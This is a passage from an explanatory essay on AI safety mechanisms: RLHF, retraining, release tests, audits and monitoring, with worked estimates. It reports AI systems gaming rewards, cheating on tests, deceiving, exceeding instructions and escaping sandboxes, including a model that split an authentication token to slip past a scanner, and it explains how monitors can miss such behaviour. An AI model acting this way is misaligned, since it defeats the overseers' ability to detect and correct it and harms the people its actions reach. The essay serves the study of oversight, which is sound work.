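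The deletion of the 48,218 files shows how strong this assumption is. An agent that had seen a mentor clear out ordinary folders could easily have judged a copy with links into the working project to be a similar case. If the agent's description of the situation leaves out links, a safe deletion and one that destroys the project can look identical. Plaut and colleagues allow for richer descriptions, and their theorem requires only that local generalization hold under some description. But the agent must then measure distances using that description, so somebody has to build a detector for links before anyone knows that links matter.

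### Learning where there is no way back

An agent can avoid catastrophe without being useful. The follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), also requires the agent to earn high reward, in an environment where actions can permanently change which situations come next.

A simple problem called "Heaven or Hell" shows why this is difficult. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. Many algorithms avoid the problem by assuming that the environment sometimes resets, or that the agent can always return to where it was. Others compare the agent only with what a better policy would do from the agent's current position. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because no action there would help. The follow-up instead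 starts the agent and the mentor in the same place and has each face the results of its own actions, so an agent that enters Hell on its first move has regret of T − 1 if the mentor chose Heaven.

The central result is that an algorithm with a sufficiently general guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. This is surprising, because an agent could avoid most catastrophes by doing nothing. But the guarantee covers every pattern of danger consistent with local generalization, so it still applies if we define the danger as drifting away from the situations the mentor would have reached. An agent that also avoids this drift ends up in situations about as good as the mentor's. Total reward regret is then at most T + 1 times the regret for catastrophe, so if the regret for catastrophe goes to zero, the average reward per decision approaches the mentor's. The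 agent needs no resets and no prior knowledge of the environment, and the share of decisions on which it asks the mentor for help still goes to zero.

How quickly it does so depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The next table shows what the formulas from both papers give for a million decisions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions (n) | Added risk of catastrophe, 2024 | Share of decisions on which the agent asks, 2024 | Added risk of catastrophe, follow-up | Share of decisions on which the agent asks, follow-up |
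|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 0.53 | 53% |

The follow-up's agent asks fewer questions in exchange for a slightly weaker bound on risk. With ten dimensions, neither result is useful in practice at this scale, because the agent asks about most decisions and the bound still allows a catastrophe more than half the time. A realistic description of a customer's complaint or a company's file system would need far more than ten numbers. These are upper bounds, so a real agent might do much better, but the evidence for that would have to come from testing it.

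Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and that its bounds are only barely sublinear when n is large. They add that it needs the equivalent of a perfect detector for unfamiliar situations, which remains an open problem. Giving the agent a set of examples before it starts could considerably reduce the number of questions, because it would no longer have to learn everything by asking.

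Engineers had tried the same general idea on robots before these proofs existed. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) proposed an algorithm that learns to detect and avoid states from which a robot cannot recover alone, such as after its arm has pushed an object off the table, and asks for a person's help only when needed. A person can put the object back, whereas the proofs are about harm that nobody can repair.

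### If nobody is there to ask

A mentor may be too expensive or unavailable. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has nobody to ask but may decline to act. When it acts, it follows an existing policy that works well in familiar situations but can lose any amount in unfamiliar ones. Acting earns at most 1, and declining always earns 0.

Many learning algorithms begin by trying every option once. Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always acts on its first turn can have infinite expected regret. In their example, losses grow as situations become less familiar, and extremely unfamiliar situations are just common enough to make the average loss infinite. Real losses are finite, but even then no amount of good behaviour afterwards is certain to make up for one careless experiment.

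Caution has limits too, because an agent that declines to act doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted. If every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to find out whether acting would help, and Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can then guarantee sublinear regret. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and it stops acting even there once the evidence shows that acting is harmful.

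The model also assumes that doing nothing is always safe. That holds for an unsent email, but stopping a surgical robot halfway through an operation or a car in the fast lane can itself be the irreversible action. Engineers in such cases would first have to design a safe way to stop.

### Many small repairable changes

The dangers discussed so far come from single decisions, or from small risks of a single disaster. Christiano warned that a situation can be very risky even if every decision in it is low-stakes. In a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, AI systems could still do enormous damage if people did not understand what the pieces added up to. People could also lose control without any sudden takeover.

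The bound does not protect against this, even though ρ is small, because its derivation assumes that developers can measure how good each decision was. If nobody recognises a change as harmful, training does not discourage it, and the harm accumulates through the extra term ρε′T, which grows with every decision. The correction-window test fails for a similar reason. Each change may stay reversible for years, but the latency is unlimited if nobody detects the harm.

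Suppose the billing agent is allowed to adjust the refund rules, and the company can restore any earlier version with one command. Over two years the agent makes 3,000 small adjustments, each with a sensible explanation. Refunds for one group of customers gradually become almost impossible to get. By then other software depends on the new rules, and the staff who understood the old ones have left. The company still has every earlier version, but it no longer knows which one it wants, and restoring any of them would break something else.

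Buhl and colleagues try to quantify this kind of risk for their research agent. They ask how many bad actions, Z, the agent would need to cause an unacceptable outcome, and whether its error rate allows that many in one run. An agent that takes 1,000 actions and errs in 1 per cent of them has an expected total of ten bad actions. That is reassuring if sabotage needs 50, but not if it needs only one, which is the high-stakes case. The count has to start again with each run, so the regular resets of the datacentre are essential. Buhl and colleagues note that an agent might interfere with the resets, or that its copies might coordinate across runs without communicating, because they come from the same underlying system.

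Even with working resets, an agent could mislead researchers over a long period with statements that are technically true. Buhl and colleagues say their checks may miss errors that are harmless individually but harmful together, and that they are still working on methods to catch them. This concern and Christiano's warning are both arguments about what could happen, and neither source gives a recorded case.

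A blocking method that judges one action at a time has the same weakness. An approver who saw each of the 3,000 refund adjustments separately could reasonably have allowed every one. To catch the trend, someone would have to compare the current rules with those from two years ago and be able to tell which customers were worse off.

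## Training on feedback and retraining after errors

If the billing agent keeps leaking account details, its developers can retrain the model behind it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the original model, which developers repeat in rounds. With release and use included, a full cycle has seven steps:

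1. The model writes several outputs for the same task, such as two replies to one complaint.
2. People say which output they prefer.
3. The developers fit a reward model, a second model that learns to predict these preferences and can score any output.
4. They train the original model to write outputs that score highly.
5. They release it.
6. They gather new failures from complaints, ratings and records of use.
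7. They use these failures in another round of training.

In a common version of step 3, the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B). The predicted chance that a person prefers A is then

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If a careful reply scores 2 and a leaky one scores 0, the predicted chance that a person prefers the careful reply is 88 per cent. The developers adjust the reward model until it gives high probabilities to the choices people made. Step 4 then maximises the average score, usually minus a penalty for moving far from the original model. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on outputs from the earlier model, so its scores for very different outputs may be unreliable.

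### Where errors enter

Some errors come from the ratings. A rater who sees two emails but not the customer database can't tell that one contains a stranger's address. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged a robotic hand from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewers and an object instead of reaching for it, which looked the same to the raters. Better images might have solved that problem, but more information and time do not always help. In another experiment they cite, people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries still missed over half of the critical errors. Casper and colleagues class this difficulty as fundamental, meaning that only a method other than RLHF could fully overcome it.

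The reward model learns what people approve of, which may not be correct. If raters like confident replies, a confident wrong one can score well. Step 4 then favours whatever scores highly, including outputs that exploit a flaw in the scoring.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two such flaws at Cursor, which trains its coding model, Composer, on how users respond to it. Cursor used to discard training examples that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid a low score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor began counting invalid calls as failures, and changed the reward for edits after monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer of them.

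| Where the error enters | Example | What a repair involves |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | The rater cannot see whose address is in the email | Show raters more, collect new preferences, then repeat steps 3 and 4 |
| Reward model | Confident wrong replies score highly | Add examples that expose the flaw, refit the model, then repeat step 4 |
| Optimisation | Broken tool calls escape a low score | Correct the reward, then repeat step 4 |
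| Use after release | Customers make requests that nobody sampled | Collect the failures and repeat the cycle |

The time this takes varies widely. Cursor can release a new version of Composer about every five hours, including regression testing, because it has many users and most of them react to an edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks. Even five hours is 2,000 times as long as the nine seconds an agent took to delete the PocketOS database.

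OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much slower repair. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, the company found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent. The increase seemed harmless, and staff found the cause only after the habit became more obvious in GPT-5.4. A reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality tended to favour answers that mentioned creatures like goblins. That personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 per cent of its uses of "goblin", but the habit had also spread to responses without it.

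OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, about four months after the first clear sign of the problem. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but these repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. When employees tested that model, it had the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it. The delay did little harm because the problem was only references to goblins.

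### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to correct a more serious error in GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. An update had made it sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and the status of the rollback on 29 April comes from The Decoder (2025).

| Date | Event |
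|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes from early use and feedback that the behaviour is unacceptable, and changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the previous version, and paying users are due to get it later that day |

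The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. User feedback, which is supposed to correct a model's errors, probably helped cause this one.

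OpenAI had a chance to stop the update before release, when some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the formal tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI made the urgent repair without retraining. The new instructions reduced the problem within hours, and the rollback worked because OpenAI still had the previous model. About five days passed between the first release and the end of the rollback, and detecting the problem took roughly three of them.

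Restoring the model did not undo the conversations people had already had with it. According to OpenAI, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and many people were using ChatGPT for personal advice at the time. For example, a user who sent a cruel message on Friday with the model's encouragement could apologise on Tuesday, but the recipient would already have read it. In its account, OpenAI gives no figure for how many people acted on such advice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so if one in a million did something irreversible, that would be 500 people.

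OpenAI afterwards added a check for sycophancy to its pre-release tests and committed to withholding models with such behavioural problems, even when other measurements look good.

### Correction or prevention?

RLHF is corrective in that it uses bad outputs people have already seen and relies on further rounds to deal with the rest. Manheim and Homewood nevertheless call it control that acts in advance, because the training happens before the model answers and keeps it from writing harmful answers it may still be capable of producing. If a user later retrains the model to remove its safeguards, the control has failed, but it did exist. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, similarly place RLHF in "forward alignment", which seeks safety through training and design. The contrasting category, "backward alignment", includes monitoring and other measures that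 limit harm from an imperfect system.

Both classifications are correct because they apply to different actions. When developers first train the billing agent, the bad emails it learns from are usually samples that no customer receives. When they retrain it after a real leak, they are too late to protect the customer whose details it sent, but they can make another leak less likely.

Training still can't stop any particular email. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* reports that an update on 3 October 2025 reduced ChatGPT's undesired responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 per cent, which left 20 to 35 per cent of them. Suppose the billing agent sends 10,000 emails a month and leaks details in one per thousand. An 80 per cent reduction cuts the expected number of leaks from ten a month to two. If leaks are independent, the company still has only about a 14 per cent chance of a month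 without one.

RLHF is preventive, but it is not a blocking method. A human reviewer can hold a particular email, ask a colleague about it or refuse to send it, whereas the developers have no further say in what happens to that email once training is over. This difference remains even if the reviewer catches only 80 per cent of the bad emails and lets through as many as a model trained with RLHF would send.

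The company can use both. If the reviewer also catches 80 per cent of the two leaks that remain after retraining, the expected number of leaks falls to 0.4 a month. This assumes that the remaining leaks are not mainly the ones reviewers find hardest to recognise. Manheim and Homewood note that control in advance may be the only workable option when an agent acts too fast for review or review costs too much.

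Adding more kinds of training may help less than adding a reviewer. Dung and Mai compared RLHF with training on another AI's ratings and with using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. In their analysis, these methods share almost all their failure modes, including deceptive behaviour that emerges early in training and unsafe generalisation to new situations. Ten safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together. Dung and Mai's comparison is theoretical and they call it exploratory, but they cite an experiment in which several standard training methods together failed to remove a "backdoor", a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers.

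### Repairing failures that people can measure

The best recent evidence for retraining comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and checked the score. They repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

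Three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, measured each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one the training had closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 40 to 70 per cent has closed half of the gap to 100 per cent. The benchmark results were combined with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53 per cent. Methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions were also rejected.

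For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations designed to provoke them. Results from optimising against a single benchmark did not generalise, which helps explain how the GPT-4o update could please users on one measure and make the model worse on another.

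The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers had proposed ideas for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23 to 29 per cent of the gap, so most of the measured problem remained.

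A further test was closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours used about 2,400 training examples, and the model trained on them scored 65 per cent for alignment in simulated conversations. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent after Anthropic's full training. The test covered only the same ten failures.

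These results make it plausible that developers could greatly reduce a known fault in the billing agent within days if they can write good tests for it. Chen and colleagues say that an unknown failure gives the agents nothing to optimise against, and that failures which appear only during days of work would make every attempt slow. They did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training. The agents also needed supervision, because they cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, most often by resubmitting an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score.

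### Tasks that must go right the first time

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) focus on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Their main example is using a large body of research to decide whether a new, more powerful AI system is safe to deploy.

If developers train an agent on people's approval of its judgements, they reward answers that convince people, including wrong ones. The errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Combining evidence about a system's safety is also hard. Ten studies that each suggest a system is safe may all rest on the same mistaken assumption, and anyone who treats them as independent will be far too confident.

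Most sciences recover from errors like these by continuing to test their ideas. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an "aether", until experiments and a new theory led them to abandon it. They could be wrong for decades without serious harm. But a company that wrongly concludes its system is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake, with results that Bowkis and colleagues argue could be catastrophic. People therefore need agents that perform such tasks reliably the first time, because they cannot count on another round of feedback.

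This argument is about future systems, and the paper reports no experiment that tests it. People can measure most of the current failures the paper cites. On impossible coding tasks, for instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time. Such behaviour is a natural target for the retraining that Chen and colleagues studied, though they accept that their results may not extend to work that is hard to supervise. The two papers are compatible, but it remains uncertain whether the most dangerous failures will first appear in a form that people can recognise, measure and survive.

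One proposal for supervising difficult work is debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge rewards the winner. Ideally, each system exposes the other's errors, so the judge needs less expertise. In their safety case for a research agent, Buhl and colleagues argue that debate training could limit how often the agent makes mistakes, and that continued training would keep the error rate from rising during use. The developers would use debate to evaluate every action the agent takes and would retrain the agent at regular intervals.

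An action can therefore take effect before retraining corrects the behaviour. Buhl and colleagues accept this inside the agent's offline datacentre, but they apply a stricter check to the research paper that leaves it. A checking model debates the paper several times, and people use it only if it passes every time. If a false paper had a 20 per cent chance of passing each debate independently, it would pass five in a row about once in 3,000 attempts. But repeating the debates would add little protection if they tended to miss the same errors.

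Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety case this way, partly because a model might deliberately avoid good strategies during training so that training does not reinforce them. They also say that two of their four main claims fail when a few errors can cause great harm. Developers could no longer rely on continued training to keep the agent's behaviour stable, and the remaining mistakes would no longer be tolerable. For such settings they suggest evaluating candidate actions before the agent carries one out. This would make the evaluation a blocking method, though they are far from confident that it would work.

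## Audits and monitoring

Developers can retrain a model only on failures that somebody has found. Audits look for failures at chosen times, and monitors look for them during use. Either can prevent harm only if the findings arrive in time and go to someone with the power to intervene.

Suppose the company with the billing agent hires auditors. If they test a new version in March and can veto its release in April, they can block a version that fails, preventing every leak it would have caused. Without the veto, managers can treat the test results as advice and release the version anyway. If the auditors instead review April's emails in May, customers have already read any leaked information they find. Only the first audit can block leaks, even if the auditors are equally skilled in all three cases.

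An audit of sampled records also misses many mistakes unless the sample is large. If the agent sends 10,000 emails a month and ten of them leak account details, auditors who read a random 500 have only about a 40 per cent chance of finding any of the ten. They would have to read about 2,600 to have a 95 per cent chance.

### Tests that can stop a release

Tests recently stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. The company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). People had expected the model to improve most at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1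 Astra*, 2026). Its willingness to exceed instructions mattered most for this kind of work, because a model that works alone for longer has more chances to do so.

OpenAI's decision blocked every harm customers' use of the model would have caused. It also blocked all the useful work the model would have done for them, because a release test can only accept or reject a model as a whole. If the model had passed, the tests could not have blocked any particular action it took afterwards.

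The case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a planned launch because of test results, but it doesn't show how often tests catch a dangerous model, since nobody knows how many faulty models pass. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025 passed, although some expert testers had doubts about it.

The two cases differed partly in what the tests measured and partly in what the people in charge did with the doubts. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could lead to severe harm, until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. The people who can stop a release therefore also run the business that would benefit from it. An outside auditor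 with the legal power to block a release would not have that dual role, even if the tests were identical.

Tests before release can also cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how the models instead hacked the infrastructure around the test, broke out of it and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate consequences were limited, but the fact that the models were still being tested did not protect Hugging Face.

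*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, weeks earlier, OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which advanced models accessed real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

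Testing what a model might do to customers therefore requires separate protection for everyone the model can reach during the test. The *Preparedness Framework* reflects this at its highest capability threshold, "Critical", by requiring safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, starts with containing models in sandboxes during research. Alignment tests and close monitoring come with internal use, and protection against misuse comes with external release.

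### Publishing a model's weights

Release decisions matter more when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. OpenAI could replace the faulty GPT-4o update in about a day because the model ran on servers that OpenAI controlled. If it had published the weights, people could have kept running their own copies of the faulty version.

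If the developer discovers a fault later, it can still publish a corrected version and ask websites to take down the old one, and many users will probably switch. But it can't make anybody delete a copy, see what the copies are doing, or prevent someone from retraining a copy to remove its safeguards. A criminal who finds the fault useful has the most reason to keep the old version, so the correction is least likely to reach the users who worry the developer most.

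Publishing a model also fails to meet the third of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for undo, because outsiders have received the file. The correction window ends when someone first downloads it, which may happen within minutes. A test before publication is therefore the developer's last chance to keep a dangerous model from all outsiders.

A minor case at OpenAI shows how quickly an author can lose control of published material. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It got around the sandbox meant to keep it off the internet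 and uploaded its method.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which found the submission while another company was evaluating the model on the same contest. The method was harmless, but closing the page would have been just as ineffective if it had been a way to attack a bank.

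### What a clean test can establish

Suppose testers give the billing agent 3,000 independent tasks and it makes no serious mistake. If its true chance of failure on each task is p, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

An agent that fails more often than once in 1,000 tasks has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 independent tests in a row. If an agent does pass all 3,000, statisticians therefore call 0.1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate. For any large number n of tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n.

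| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 100 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | about 1 |

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the company still can't rule out a rate of about 1,000 failures in a million actions. The real number may be much lower, even zero. But a fairly dangerous agent, one that fails once in 10,000 actions, has a 74 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and it would then fail about 100 times in a million actions.

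Whether that is acceptable depends on how repairable the failures are. A clerk might need a few days to fix a hundred wrong entries in a price list under version control. If the failures are leaked account details or unrecoverable payments, the company needs either several million tests or some protection that doesn't depend on the agent behaving well.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Testers often write a few situations and then vary the wording. If the 3,000 tests are really 100 versions each of 30 situations, and the agent's behaviour depends only on the situation, the company has effectively run 30 tests. The upper bound is then about 9.5 per cent.

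The bound also assumes that the tests come from the same mix of tasks as later use. If 2 per cent of real complaints involve two customers with the same name, and the agent confuses them one time in ten, it will fail on 0.2 per cent of complaints. That is double the 0.1 per cent bound from 3,000 clean tests. If no test involved a shared name, the testers could have calculated the bound correctly and still underestimated the failure rate.

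Tests can also differ from real use in length. The model in the NanoGPT contest needed an hour to find a hole in its sandbox, whereas earlier models had given up. A 30-minute test would have recorded no escape, however many times testers repeated it. OpenAI acknowledges that its existing pre-deployment tests missed the unwanted behaviour that staff saw during internal use, and concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything.

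A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this "eval-awareness" together with whether test results carry over to real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will only measure its best behaviour more precisely. Developers can make tests harder to tell from ordinary work, and OpenAI lists simulations of deployment among its methods. They can also keep monitoring the model after release.

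### How monitoring works

In monitoring, somebody records what the agent does, a person or program reads the record, and, when something looks wrong, the reader alerts someone who is able to act. If any part of this fails during an incident, monitoring cannot prevent or repair anything.

OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents is one of the better-documented examples. Some of these agents have access to the code behind the company's safeguards and could try to change it. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how the monitoring system worked in March 2026.

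1. The system records the whole conversation, including the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and the results that came back. Less than 0.1 per cent of traffic escapes it, mainly from unusual or local set-ups.
2. A model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each record once the session has ended. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security rules.
3. It gives the interaction a category and a level of severity, within 30 minutes of completion, and alerts people to suspicious cases.
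4. Staff from the company's safety oversight and security teams investigate, and can change the safeguards or the agent's instructions.

In one case an agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways round it, including disguising suspicious content and assembling a payload from pieces that each seemed harmless alone. It eventually switched to an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that the wording of the developers' instructions had encouraged the behaviour. It rewrote the instructions, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them.

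Over five months the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's runs. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. Real conversations triggered no alerts at the highest level, which OpenAI intended for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to investigate properly. But a monitor that checks millions of runs can easily raise more alerts than people can review. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 20 million runs over the same period, staff would have 200,000 false alarms to review, or more than 1,300 a day. The usual way to reduce false alarms is to require stronger evidence before raising an alert, but the monitor then misses more of the dangerous runs.

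The absence of top-level alerts is harder to interpret. A cautious reading of "tens of millions" is 20 million runs, for which the same 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about three expected top-level alerts. But this bound applies only to alerts, and the monitor may miss serious cases. If it recognised only a tenth of them, the data would be compatible with about 30 serious cases, and if it recognised none, the data would give no bound on their number.

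The most important measure here is the false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI could not yet measure it confidently on real and varied traffic. Its monitor had flagged every incident that employees separately reported, and it performed perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes. But employees mostly report what is easy to notice, and OpenAI accepted that the sabotage test was easier for the monitor than real use in several respects. A monitor may also share blind spots with the agents it watches if both come from similar models.

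By October 2026 OpenAI had a more elaborate system. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, followed by human response: activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal activity; then a model that reviews behaviour; an investigative agent; and an automated investigation. OpenAI evaluates the system using recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming. Audits of traffic that raised no alert are especially useful because they are a direct way to look for false negatives.

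Adding layers of monitoring does not always catch more dangerous runs. If each of four layers checked only what the previous one had flagged, and each caught 95 per cent of the dangerous runs it received, the system would catch about 81 per cent. If every layer checked every run and any of them could raise an alert, the system would catch more than 95 per cent, but people would have more false alarms to investigate. Monitoring also uses computing power. According to eWeek, OpenAI's overhaul of its safety controls in August 2026 added 20 per cent to the computing load during development.

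### Thirty minutes and nine seconds

The 30-minute limit for review in OpenAI's March system starts when a session ends. If an agent does something harmful in the first minute of an eight-hour run, the review may come eight and a half hours later, and the human investigation after that.

Even if a run ends immediately after the mistake, a 30-minute delay is 200 times as long as the PocketOS database deletion took, and about 17 times as long as the deletion of the 48,218 project files. A monitor of this kind could have reported the deletions, but the owners already knew about them. For a slower harm, the same delay may be adequate. If an agent inserts a security flaw into code that will go live tomorrow, a review within half an hour leaves most of a day to remove it.

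OpenAI's March monitor was an after-the-fact method for most single commands. IT Brief UK reports that lower latency would make the system more valuable for security and could eventually allow approval gates, which check an action before it runs. In an intermediate arrangement, the monitor reads the agent's work as it happens and can interrupt it.

### Interrupting a run

OpenAI built a monitor of this second kind after problems with the long-running model that had uploaded its results to GitHub. The model had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. During limited internal use, staff saw enough unwanted behaviour that the company paused access to the model.

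In one episode, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the evaluation's servers. A scanner detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password, and blocked the first attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them only while its program was running, so the complete token never passed through the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI concluded that monitoring also has to address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

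The new monitor reads the whole trajectory as it develops. If it detects signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the model continue.

A pause changes the deadline. When people rely on repair, they have to detect the harm and respond before it becomes permanent. With interruption, the monitor has to act before the harmful step, so what counts is the time between the first recognisable sign of trouble and that step. If this time is A and the monitor needs L to recognise the sign and stop the agent, interruption blocks the harm when

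L < A

In the NanoGPT contest, the model spent about an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox. A monitor that took one minute to recognise the attempts could have stopped it with most of that hour left, while a review after the run could only have discovered the upload. A monitor with the same delay would have saved only about 20,000 of the 48,218 files, assuming they were deleted at an even rate.

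At PocketOS, the deletion request took nine seconds, so a pause after it would have come too late. A monitor might still have helped if it had recognised an earlier sign, when the agent picked up an access token from an unrelated file. Whether it could have acted in time depends on how long the agent waited before using the token. An interrupting monitor can look for signs of trouble in a sequence with several visible steps, but it gets no warning when a harmless-looking run ends in one destructive command.

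An early pause also rests on less evidence. An agent that fails once to open a file may have made a mistake, and it is much easier to tell what is happening after ten increasingly devious attempts. Waiting for the tenth attempt reduces false alarms but uses up the time in which a pause would help. OpenAI made its first version cautious, then kept adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

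To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small number of internal tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity, but it gives no rates. The replays could not reproduce the original runs exactly, and the model did not necessarily attempt the same actions again.

One of the missed actions deserves more concern than its label suggests. With many processes stuck, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine, but the command timed out and did nothing. If OpenAI judged severity by the result, the failure looked milder than it was only because of the timeout. It is better to judge irreversible actions by what the command would have done if it had worked.

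OpenAI restored limited access to the model and reported on 20 July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in several weeks of renewed use. The report covered only internal use of that model, and monitoring one group of agents does not protect against others. The next day, the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which had begun in a cybersecurity test.

### Repairing what the monitor finds

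Developers use what a monitor detects to improve the model. After the pause, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests and found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the new model to remember them.

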